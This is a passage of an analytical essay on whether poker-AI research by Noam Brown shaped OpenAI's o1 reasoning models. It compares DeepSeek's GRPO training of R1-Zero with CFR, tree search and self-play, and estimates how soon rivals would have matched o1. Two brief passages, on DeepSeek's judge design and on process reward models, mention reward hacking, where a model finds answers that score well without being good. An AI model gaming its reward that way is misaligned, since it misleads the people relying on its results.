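The list is good evidence of who worked on the project but not of whose ideas mattered, because OpenAI put the names in alphabetical order and didn't say what each person did. One newcomer can change the direction of a project with 27 other senior people, but those who say he did need to show it.

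### The first conclusive results

Brown had been at OpenAI for perhaps three to five months when he saw conclusive results in October or November 2023. A team starting from nothing would have had to collect problems with checkable answers, build the software to train a large language model by reinforcement learning, and experiment until it found a method that worked. It seems unlikely that OpenAI did all this in so few months, and Kaiser said the work had gone on for a few years before o1's release.

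Press reports from November 2023 fit Brown's date. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Palazzolo, in *Why OpenAI’s Breakthrough Isn’t a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, described a model called Q\* that could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. The Information credited Sutskever with leading the breakthrough, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and some of their alarm looks overdone. But they appeared almost a year before o1's release, so none of the people involved could yet have been shaping the story of o1.

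OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year Brown arrived. Kaiser cited GPT-4 as an example of the pre-trained models that OpenAI used as a starting point for reasoning. If earlier attempts had stalled because the models were too weak, new attempts might have started to work that year regardless of who was on the team. Brown told Latent Space that better and faster models made it easier to run experiments, but he didn't think smarter base models were the whole explanation. He remembered gradual progress, in which early signs of success led to more experiments, which led to better signs.

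Brown's advice could still have been decisive. A good suggestion can produce results within weeks when a project already has everything needed to test it.

### Whether thinking time was already the target

People who credit poker can reply that, as Brown recalls, most of OpenAI's researchers were pursuing data efficiency and weren't focused on scaling thinking time.

The published research gives this reply some support. Verifiers and voting use extra computation to produce more solutions of about the same length, and both eventually stop helping. STaR improves the chain of thought, but the model still answers once. None of these papers was written to find out what happens when a model keeps working on a single chain for ten or a hundred times as long. Working longer on one chain is much closer to what o1 did and to what Brown kept asking for.

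Kaiser also still talks about data first, and says the basic question he always asks is whether machines can learn from less of it. But in his account, saving data is linked to thinking for longer, because a model needs more computing power to learn from fewer examples. Longer reasoning uses more computing power because a transformer compares each word with the words before it, so the number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of the text's length. If a model writes 950 words of reasoning after a 50-word question, the text becomes 20 times longer and the comparisons increase about 400-fold. The model can also set the length of its own reasoning. Someone who started with Kaiser's question could therefore have arrived at long chains of thought. But Kaiser gave this explanation a year after o1 came out, and may have understood the connection less clearly in 2021.

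People at OpenAI were already thinking about test-time compute, contrary to the stronger version of the reply. McGrew remembers experiments with it around 2020, and Cobbe and colleagues published measurements of it in 2021. If the rumour about GPT-Zero is true, Sutskever also had a project on it. But OpenAI may not have believed that one chain of thought could keep improving with length. Lightman remembers Brown urging the team to let the model think for longer, which is consistent with this.

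Reinforcement learning might have led the team to longer answers anyway. If OpenAI's early models wrote longer answers as they became more accurate, as Brown's slides show DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, even researchers who cared only about accuracy would have noticed the pattern.

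## Whether any poker algorithm survives in reasoning models

OpenAI's researchers have said little about how o1 works. When Sequoia Capital asked, Ilge Akkaya said the o1 models "are trained with RL to be able to think." RL, or reinforcement learning, could mean poker-style self-play or simply a reward for correct answers, so her description rules out very little.

DeepSeek explained its reasoning model in far more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1, higher than the 74% OpenAI had first announced. R1's training method was therefore enough to produce a model of about o1's ability, though OpenAI may have used a different method.

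### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, some of which used reasoning that people had helped to rewrite. An experimental version, R1-Zero, is simpler to follow. It started as a language model with nothing but pre-training and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
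2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics, an answer gets 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. The model also earns a reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage.
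4. Training changes the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

For answer *i* with score *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. The table shows how these numbers change with question difficulty.

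| Correct answers out of 16 | Average score | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the accuracy score. The starting model must therefore already be able to solve some of the questions. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which failed to improve on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Only larger models made substantial progress, which is consistent with Brown's remark that the reasoning approach would have done almost nothing for GPT-2.

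Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β *D*(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, an update would gain nothing by making a good answer more than 1.2 times as probable, so a few lucky answers couldn't change the network too much at once. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the KL divergence, which piKL also uses.

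At each training step, the model wrote 512 answers to 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and its chains of thought reached thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), although the reward did not depend on length. Partway through training, the model began to write "wait" much more often as it reconsidered earlier steps in its reasoning.

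DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the limit. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. This is the closest public parallel to Lightman's story about letting the model think for longer, and in DeepSeek's case the limit was raised during training. But the result comes from a single run, with no reported comparison run that kept the old limit.

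The choice of algorithm may also have affected the length of answers. GRPO is a variation on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers of language models had used for years. PPO usually applies the penalty for diverging from the reference model at every token, so a longer answer can accumulate a larger penalty. DeepSeek argued that this may keep answers from getting longer. A laboratory could therefore have applied reinforcement learning to language models without seeing long chains of thought appear.

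### Comparing the parts

The table compares R1-Zero and o1 with the main parts of the poker programs.

| Part of the poker programs | R1-Zero | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret minimization | Absent: training keeps no running totals of regret | Unknown |
| Equilibrium as the goal | Absent: the goal is a correct answer | Unknown |
| Subgame solving | Absent: no separate solver runs while the model answers | Unknown |
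| Belief tracking | Absent as a separate calculation | Unknown |
| Self-play against an opponent | Absent: the model learns from its own answers to set questions | Unknown |
| A trained policy plus thinking time | Present | Present |

The "unknown" entries for o1 reflect OpenAI's secrecy, but the first five parts are probably absent from o1. R1 reached about the same AIME score without them, and nothing OpenAI has published mentions regret, equilibrium or subgames.

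If any poker algorithm survives in reasoning models in a hidden form, the best candidate is regret minimization, because CFR and GRPO both start by subtracting an average. CFR subtracts the current strategy's average payoff from an action's payoff, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from an answer's score, and both then favour whatever did better than average.

But CFR adds the difference to running totals kept throughout training and calculates its next strategy from them. GRPO uses the difference to update the network and then discards it. CFR also estimates what the alternatives at each decision would have earned, while GRPO scores only complete answers that the model has written. CFR's guarantee applies to the average of all its strategies, whereas DeepSeek used the final network.

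Comparing an outcome with an average is common in reinforcement learning. PPO does it too, using a second network to estimate the expected reward. DeepSeek's account traces GRPO to PPO and gives no sign that CFR influenced it.

The last row of the table shows the real similarity. R1 goes further than the poker programs in one way, because it learned how long to write, whereas Libratus's developers decided where in the hand its search would begin. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens for a question such as 1 + 1. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it used under 7,000 tokens for the easier ones and over 18,000 for the hardest.

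### Why mathematics has little use for poker's methods

Much of the work on Libratus dealt with a problem caused by hidden information. In the coin game, player two couldn't work out how to guess without knowing what player one would have earned by selling the coin. Safe subgame solving puts the option to sell back into the calculation.

A mathematics problem has no such option to restore. Someone who has reduced an equation to (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) = 0 can find the solutions, 2 and 3, from that line alone. It doesn't matter that they could have used the quadratic formula at the start, and nobody chose the route to mislead them.

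Balanced strategies have no purpose here for the same reason. Pluribus had to work out what it would do with every hand it could hold, because opponents could learn about its cards from its bets. A reasoning model loses nothing by giving the correct answer every time. R1-Zero did choose its words partly at random in training, but this was to produce 16 different attempts to compare, rather than to hide information.

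The solver also doesn't need ReBeL's table of probabilities for another player's cards. A person solving an equation may not know which method will work, but no other player holds that information and reveals it through their moves.

The nearest thing to an opponent in this kind of training is the program that scores the answers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because in large-scale training a model tends to find answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. It resembles the failure of unsafe subgame solving, in which a strategy that looked good under a fixed assumption lost to an opponent who exploited that assumption. DeepSeek's remedy was to use questions with definite answers and check the model's answers by rule, which owed nothing to game theory.

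Some tasks for language models do involve hidden information, such as a negotiation in which the buyer doesn't know the seller's lowest price. Brown told Latent Space that he used to think a program had to model other agents explicitly, since they act unpredictably and have their own aims. He now thinks that sufficiently capable models learn to do this without a separate component. If he is right, poker's explicit belief tracking might not return even for tasks with hidden information. This is one researcher's forecast, though he has spent much of his career on the explicit approach and gains little by abandoning it.

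### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

R1 uses neither poker's algorithms nor Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method from Go, which DeepSeek tried and abandoned. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, which served as the moves. A value network, trained beforehand, estimated how promising each partial answer was, and the search used these estimates to find complete answers. The researchers then trained the model and the value network on the results and planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaGo Zero had done.

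They ran into two difficulties. There were too many possible continuations to search, so they limited how many branches could grow from each step, but the model could then get stuck choosing the best of a few poor options. Every step of the search also relied on estimates from a value network, which proved hard to train well enough for the model to keep improving.

DeepSeek's discussion of PPO helps explain why partial answers are hard to judge. The ability to backtrack makes chains of thought useful, but it also means that a model may write something wrong and correct it a page later. Judging the first half of an answer therefore requires predicting whether the model will correct its mistakes.

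Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, caused trouble for similar reasons. Researchers have to define a step and then determine whether each one is right. Human labels are slow to collect, and labels from other models can be unreliable. Using a learned reward model also invites reward hacking. However, DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs in 2023.

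DeepSeek described these as early failures and said they don't prove the methods unworkable. OpenAI could have succeeded where DeepSeek didn't. But R1 matched o1 without tree search, so o1's performance is not evidence that OpenAI used it.

### Why MCTS suits Go better than language

Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, discussed the same problem in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Eric Jang*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarized the explanation in two points in his study notes for the episode, *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). A Go player has at most 361 legal moves, while the number of possible next thoughts has no practical limit. It is also much harder to predict whether a half-written chain of thought will succeed than to predict who will win from a Go position.

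The first problem is the number of possible sequences. A model that chooses each token from 100,000 options can produce 10⁵⁰ different sequences of only ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are far too numerous to list.

MCTS chooses where to look using a rule that depends on visiting promising moves many times. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that language undermines this rule, because the model would almost never produce the same next thought twice. If 50 simulations begin at the same point and each writes a different thought, every branch has one visit. Each branch's "average" value is then a single estimate, with no later visits to look further ahead and correct it.

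When MCTS works, it has a large advantage over the way DeepSeek trained R1. In Go, the search usually finds a better move at every turn, and the network can learn from each one. Reinforcement learning like R1's assigns a single score to a whole answer, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a useless detour in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

Patel's notes illustrate the problem with two evenly matched Go programs that play 100 games of about 300 moves each. Perhaps one game is decided by a better move, and the rest by chance. A program that copies the winners has to find that move among about 30,000 that made no difference. GRPO gets around this by brute force, because over millions of answers, useful steps appear in successful ones more often than useless steps do.

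Jang also pointed out that if the value network is wrong about the positions where the search stops, the errors pass back up the tree and can make the final choice worse than the network's first guess. In Go, the definite result at the end of the game helps correct the estimates. He thought the question of search was still open for language models and didn't rule out forward search returning in some other form.

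### Search inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model might have learned to search without anyone writing a search algorithm. Patel suggested this to Jang, describing a model that tries an approach, goes back when that fails, and tries another. "Seemingly, yeah," Jang replied, but added that he doesn't do research on reasoning. DeepSeek similarly describes its training as a way to encourage "in-context search", meaning search that the model carries out in its own text.

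R1-Zero's behaviour supports this description. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of backtracking after pre-training, yet it increasingly checked its steps and explored alternatives. The final R1 is weaker evidence because DeepSeek did give it examples of reflective, first-person reasoning. DeepSeek warned that R1's lifelike style mostly reflects the choice of those examples.

Lightman told Sequoia Capital that during preparation for the programming Olympiad, o1 solved one problem by persisting with a strange method that puzzled colleagues who knew competitive programming well. He thought o1 hadn't learned the usual solution and "banged its head until it found something else."

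Trying again within one chain of reasoning seems to achieve more than starting afresh each time. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems with one attempt and only 13.4% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. R1 solved 79.8% with one attempt. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model can use its earlier mistakes within a long chain but not across separate attempts. The comparison doesn't prove this, because R1 also had a great deal of training that GPT-4o lacked.

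R1's own search is far from complete. Taking a majority vote over its answers raised its score to 86.7%, and for 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts was right. So R1 sometimes continues with a wrong idea to the end of a chain when another attempt would have found the answer.

R1's written reasoning is search in this report's loose sense. R1 has no stored tree, no count of visits and no fixed rule for choosing the next branch. Its only record of what it has tried is the text. We can't tell from that text whether the network's internal calculations also resemble a search algorithm.

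### Where tree search still helps

DeepSeek reported that MCTS can improve a finished model's answers when a good value network guides it, but DeepSeek had difficulty using the search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds. In reviewing earlier research, *DeepSeek-R1* also lists MCTS among the methods that explore possible solutions more effectively.

Formal proof is the most promising place for search. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step and can report exactly what remains to be proved. This gives a search program definite positions and legal moves, much as the rules of Go do. Polu and Sutskever's 2020 theorem prover searched for proofs this way and easily beat the best earlier system, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search.

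DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions it used to train R1 because it couldn't reliably tell whether an ordinary written proof was correct. Jang, too, thought that mathematics suits search better than most uses of language do, because a mathematician can often see which paths look promising and back out of the others. He contrasted it with a business negotiation, which is less like a tree.

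If explicit search has survived in language models, it is therefore most likely to be found in formal proof. Even there, the method would be closer to the search used in Go than to the search used in poker. A proof has no hidden information, so CFR and safe subgame solving are unnecessary.

### Why self-play doesn't carry over

Both the poker programs and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by playing against themselves. Brown told Latent Space that many people expect language models to do the same. In his comparison with AlphaGo, self-play would be the third stage, after pre-training and test-time compute.

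He thinks the comparison fails here. In chess and Go, self-play converges on a minimax strategy, which is clearly what a player wants. Outside two-player zero-sum games, such a defensive strategy may not be useful, and researchers have to decide what the system should aim for instead.

Brown's example was a game in which one model sets mathematics problems and another solves them. If the first scores whenever the second fails, this is a two-player zero-sum game. The problem-setter can do well by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is difficult for a language model, but practising such problems wouldn't make the model better at mathematics in general.

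Self-play fails here because winning the invented game has little to do with being good at mathematics. Convergence isn't the problem, since the game is zero-sum and minimax is still the right way to play it. Poker's rules already define the player's goal, so developers only have to find a strategy, whereas in mathematics someone would first have to invent a game whose best strategy is worth learning. Researchers may manage this, since Brown called self-play in such settings "much more difficult" rather than impossible.

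R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, and GRPO judged each of the 16 answers in a group against the others. A known solution decided each answer's score, so one answer couldn't do better by making another do worse, and all 16 could be right. The answers therefore weren't opponents, as they would be in self-play, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero.

Brown's view that poker-style search would not have led to general reasoning is more convincing because he helped invent the techniques and would gain credit if o1 turned out to use them.

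### The penalty that piKL and language models share

Brown's games research and the training of reasoning models do share one piece of mathematics, a penalty based on the KL divergence. The planning method behind Cicero, piKL, subtracts this penalty, and so does GRPO, which is used to train reasoning models.

In 2019, two years before the piKL paper, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the same kind of KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. OpenAI therefore did not need to learn it from Brown, who arrived in 2023.

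The two penalties also have different purposes. piKL's penalty keeps the planner close to human play. R1-Zero's penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point in stages. This was meant to keep training stable while leaving the model room to explore.

R1-Zero's output did depart from ordinary human writing, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought. This recalls Bakhtin and colleagues' warning that programs left to communicate through self-play wouldn't invent English. Rewarding correct answers didn't keep the model in one language, so for R1, DeepSeek added a reward for using a single language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

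### How language models play poker

If training had taught language models something like poker's algorithms, it should show in how they play poker. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested language models on several realistic poker tasks and examined both their reasoning and their play. The models could not compete with traditional poker algorithms.

The researchers found three recurring faults. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game, and often acted against their own reasoning, like a player who explains why a hand is too weak to call and then calls.

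Poker is particularly hard to handle with a chain of thought. An equilibrium strategy may require a player to bluff with a certain hand 30% of the time, and the right percentage depends on what the player would do with every other hand. Someone who reasons only about the two cards they hold can make a sensible argument for betting and another for folding, but can't work out the percentage from either. CFR calculates it by adjusting the strategy for all the hands together.

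The researchers trained a model further, first to imitate good play and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded individual steps. Its explanations improved, but its play was still not accurate enough. They then built ToolPoker, which lets the language model consult an external solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play. ToolPoker had the best results of the methods they tested, and its explanations followed game theory closely. In this system, poker's equilibrium methods work alongside the language model as a separate tool.

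*PokerSkill* (2026), which appeared three months later, claims instead that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. If that holds up, the earlier failures may have been due more to how researchers set up the models than to the models' abilities.

A claim that a language model plays poker at an expert level needs a lot of evidence, because luck has a large effect on results. Even Pluribus's win over 10,000 hands was only borderline significant. Expert play also wouldn't show that the model had learned anything like CFR. People have written a great deal about poker strategy, including advice based on solvers, and a model could have picked up much of it in pre-training.

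## When reasoning models would have arrived without the poker work

Reasoning models appear to contain no poker algorithm, so poker research could have brought them forward only through people and ideas. How much it did so depends on what one imagines taking away:

- No poker research: Libratus and Pluribus never exist, and Brown never loses the 2015 match that made him think about search. He may not work on AI at all, since he had planned a doctorate in economics until game theory drew him to computer science. AlphaGo still beats Lee Sedol, and OpenAI still trains verifiers.
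- Authors elsewhere: The research happens and anyone can read it, but Brown, Lerer and Alexander Wei never join OpenAI. The o1 team loses Brown's insistence on thinking time, and another laboratory may gain it.
- No o1 release: The poker research and Brown's career stay as they were, but OpenAI's project fails or the company keeps the model to itself. Other laboratories never see a public demonstration that the approach works.

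In each case, the delay is the number of months from o1-preview's release on 12 September 2024 to when a laboratory would first have released a comparable model to the public.

### How rivals limit the delay

Suppose that OpenAI would have finished o1 *d* months late without Brown. Suppose also that the fastest rival, with no o1 to learn from, would have released a comparable model *r* months after September 2024. The public would have waited for whichever came first:

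delay = min(*d*, *r*)

If *d* is 12 and *r* is 8, the wait is eight months and the rival releases first. If *d* is 2 and *r* is still 8, OpenAI releases first after two months, so the rival's date makes no difference. Even if Brown was indispensable to OpenAI, he saved everyone else at most *r* months.

If OpenAI had not released o1, the delay would have been *r*, so evidence about rivals matters in all three cases. If Brown had worked elsewhere, *r* might have been smaller, because he could have joined the rival and sped up its work.

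### What other laboratories published

| Date | Paper or model | Developer | Days from o1-preview | Connection with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek | −220 | Introduced GRPO, which later trained R1 |
| 25 July 2024 | AlphaProof | Google DeepMind | −49 | Joined a language model to AlphaZero's training method |
| 6 August 2024 | Snell and colleagues' paper on test-time compute | UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind | −37 | Compared thinking time with model size |
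| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | +69 | DeepSeek compared it with o1-preview |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | +77 | No start date in the announcement |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | +98 | No start date in the announcement |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | +130 | DeepSeek called o1 the first to scale thinking time with longer chains of thought |
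| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | +130 | No start date in the announcement |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | +165 | No start date in the announcement |

DeepSeekMath, AlphaProof and the paper on test-time compute each contained part of what made o1 work. All three came out before o1, so they can't have been copied from it.

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek therefore had GRPO, the algorithm it later used to train R1, seven months before o1 appeared. But from a gain of five points, few could have predicted how the algorithm would affect a much larger model that was allowed to write at length.

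AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and some solutions took up to three days. Google DeepMind combined a language model, reinforcement learning and very long computation by building on its own work in Go, which is good evidence that the general idea didn't depend on the poker research.

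*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined when it is better to use extra computation to answer a question than to train a larger model. On problems that a small model already solved some of the time, extra computation while answering let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, additional pre-training helped more.

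None of this work trained a general language model to reason at length in ordinary words. But someone who had followed all of it would have had most of the necessary ideas and a reason to combine them. As Irpan (2024) argued in *Late o1 Thoughts*, a researcher who thinks computing power is what limits language models should look for new ways to use it. Test-time compute was the obvious option, since a query still cost almost nothing.

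The later models are harder to interpret because a release date doesn't show whether a laboratory was already on the same path or changed course after seeing o1. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and the host of Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* found it hard to believe that the timing was an accident. The two companies may have timed their announcements against each other. They may also have both begun serious work on the day in September when OpenAI showed them what was possible.

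DeepSeek released its first reasoning model only 69 days after o1-preview, but it didn't have to build everything from nothing in that time because it already had GRPO and the software to run it. There were also doubts about how good DeepSeek's model was. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), writing 74 days after o1-preview's announcement, warned that competitors' models often match a leader on benchmarks and then disappoint in use, and added that o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, which OpenAI was still training.

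R1 is therefore a safer marker than the preview. TechNode's *Silicon Valley stunned as China's DeepSeek-R1 surpasses US AI giants* (2025) dates its release to 20 January. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

### Whether DeepSeek found the idea independently

The best-known evidence for a short gap is a post on X by Mark Chen, one of o1's leaders at OpenAI. On 28 January 2025, he congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

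Chen knew how o1 worked, so he could compare the two methods, which outsiders couldn't. He was also conceding something to a competitor in a week when R1 was making investors doubt American AI companies. But he still credited OpenAI with being first, and he said only "some of the core ideas," so we don't know how many the two methods didn't share.

"Independently" can also mean either that DeepSeek worked out the method without being told it, or that it would have looked for the method at the same time without o1. Chen's statement supports the first but doesn't show the second. DeepSeek knew that o1 existed, much as a student who solves a textbook problem without looking at the solution still knows that there is one. The first version of its paper on R1 credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to scale test-time computation by lengthening the chain of thought.

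Some people have questioned even the first kind of independence. Fortune's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported indications that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to start off R1's reasoning. In a 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. According to Geo News' *Is DeepSeek distilling US models to train its own models?*, the memo described accounts that hid where their requests came from and employees who wrote code to collect outputs from American models.

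OpenAI was accusing a competitor, and the passages quoted from its memo don't show that R1 learned to reason from o1. OpenAI had also hidden o1's chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, so anyone copying o1 would mostly have seen finished answers. Copying could still have helped indirectly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reported that DeepSeek acknowledged the base model's training data may have unintentionally included text from OpenAI's models.

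Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. If he is right, the only thing a laboratory with a strong base model may have needed from o1 was the right plan.

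### Why rivals might have taken much longer

The plan may have been the scarce part. In Brown's story, the researcher who left OpenAI before o1's announcement joined a laboratory that changed its whole research agenda only after o1 came out. Brown told Latent Space that the coworkers' reaction changed the researcher's mind.

Someone at that laboratory already knew of OpenAI's early results but hadn't thought them important. That judgement was the obstacle, and o1's release removed it for every laboratory at once. If other laboratories were in the same position, their quick releases after September 2024 show how fast they could follow OpenAI, but not how fast they would have discovered the approach themselves.

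The story has weaknesses as evidence. Brown told it second-hand and named neither the person nor the laboratory. The researcher presumably couldn't share OpenAI's secrets with new colleagues, so the laboratory as a whole may have known nothing about them. Even a laboratory that changes its whole agenda may already have had a small team working on the problem, and that team would have continued without o1.

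The history of computer poker also suggests that a good idea can go unused for years. The annual competition that Brown's slides describe gave research groups a clear score and a regular chance to win. Any of them could have improved its program a great deal by having it search during play, but most of the effort went into scaling. Language-model developers in 2023 were in a similar position, but they had AlphaGo and the finished poker programs to learn from and far more money for experiments.

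Rivals might also have put their effort into a substitute. Brown told Latent Space that before o1, developers did a lot of engineering to get reasoning out of ordinary models by calling GPT-4o many times and passing the results along. Reasoning models later made much of this engineering unnecessary, and sometimes harmful. Without o1, these systems would have kept improving for a while, and a laboratory satisfied with its own system might have been slower to look for a simpler method.

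The way other laboratories were organized also held them back. In the same interview, Brown said that OpenAI worked like a startup that could concentrate its resources on one bet, while others had worked more like universities. A laboratory that divides its computers among dozens of teams can find a promising early result and still fail to scale it up. Brown thought many laboratories had since become more like OpenAI.

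Once o1 was public, much less judgement was necessary. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, written soon after the launch, was roughly right in describing long reasoning chains, a lot of reinforcement learning and a new relationship between performance and inference compute. Details remained scarce, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* noted that the field had no clear founding paper on reasoning models until DeepSeek published one.

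Rivals had also become faster at catching up with OpenAI. Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* says that in the days of GPT-3, rivals needed months or longer to absorb OpenAI's innovations, and freely available models might take a year. With o1 as a target, an open model caught up in just over four months. Independent discovery would have taken longer, because those four months cover only the work that followed the hardest decision.

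### The limit set by base models

Neither Brown nor a rival could have produced o1 much before language models were good enough for its reasoning approach to work. Brown compared using the approach on GPT-2 to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess, which wouldn't help even if the pigeon thought for a thousand years.

Weak models gain so little because they rarely produce a correct answer to learn from. In R1-Zero's training, which used 32 questions per step, a question taught the model nothing about accuracy if all 16 answers were wrong. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one answer is right is

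1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of 16 answers right | Such questions in a step of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |

The last row uses R1-Zero's AIME score before reinforcement learning. A model with a 0.01% chance of answering correctly would produce a correct answer about once in every 20 steps, and it would learn nothing from almost all its computation. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a developer can start a weak model on easier ones, but the model then has much more to learn.

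Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the same point to Science News. If the right answer is already among a model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely one. The base model for R1 was more accurate on reasoning problems than GPT-4o, so training had many good guesses to reinforce.

The hosts of Latent Space suggested that OpenAI couldn't have gone straight from GPT-3 to o1 and needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, though they noted that nobody had tested this. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about half a year after the results that convinced Brown. Unless the team had an early version, GPT-4o can't have been necessary for the breakthrough, but it may have helped with the finished product.

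Brown thought the approach "could have happened earlier", but he didn't say how much earlier. If GPT-4 was good enough and GPT-2 was not, the approach first became possible between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI had conclusive results within a year of GPT-4's release, so having the idea sooner would have saved little time.

The same limit also makes long delays less likely. By December 2024, DeepSeek had released V3, whose base version it used for R1, and several other companies had models of similar strength. A researcher at any of them who tried plain reinforcement learning on mathematics and allowed long responses could have seen what DeepSeek saw. With GPT-2, the same experiment would have failed and perhaps discouraged people from repeating it.

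### "Twenty years earlier"

In March 2025, Brown said on a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference that some forms of reasoning AI could have come 20 years earlier. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice-president of applied deep learning research, was also on the panel. Conference Intel's *Advancing AI Reasoning* describes a discussion that went from poker and Diplomacy to open-ended problems.

This is compatible with what he said about GPT-2, which didn't exist in 2005, if "some forms" means programs such as Libratus and Pluribus. Poker programs needed better algorithms more than better hardware. Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute. If a processor core in 2005 was ten times slower, the same computation would have taken 124,000 core hours, or about 52 days on 100 cores. A university could have managed that, although fitting the strategy into memory would have been hard. The algorithms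 missing in 2005 were CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, and the search methods that followed it.

No such argument works for o1. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ per second, so it would have needed roughly 35 years to train GPT-3. And GPT-3 may not have been strong enough to serve as the base for a model like o1.

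Brown's remark is therefore evidence about how long researchers neglected thinking time in games, but it isn't good evidence that better ideas would have brought forward a reasoning language model by anything like 20 years. It does fit his view that people overlook this kind of computation even when it is feasible, which is the main reason to think his presence at OpenAI made a difference.

### OpenAI without Brown

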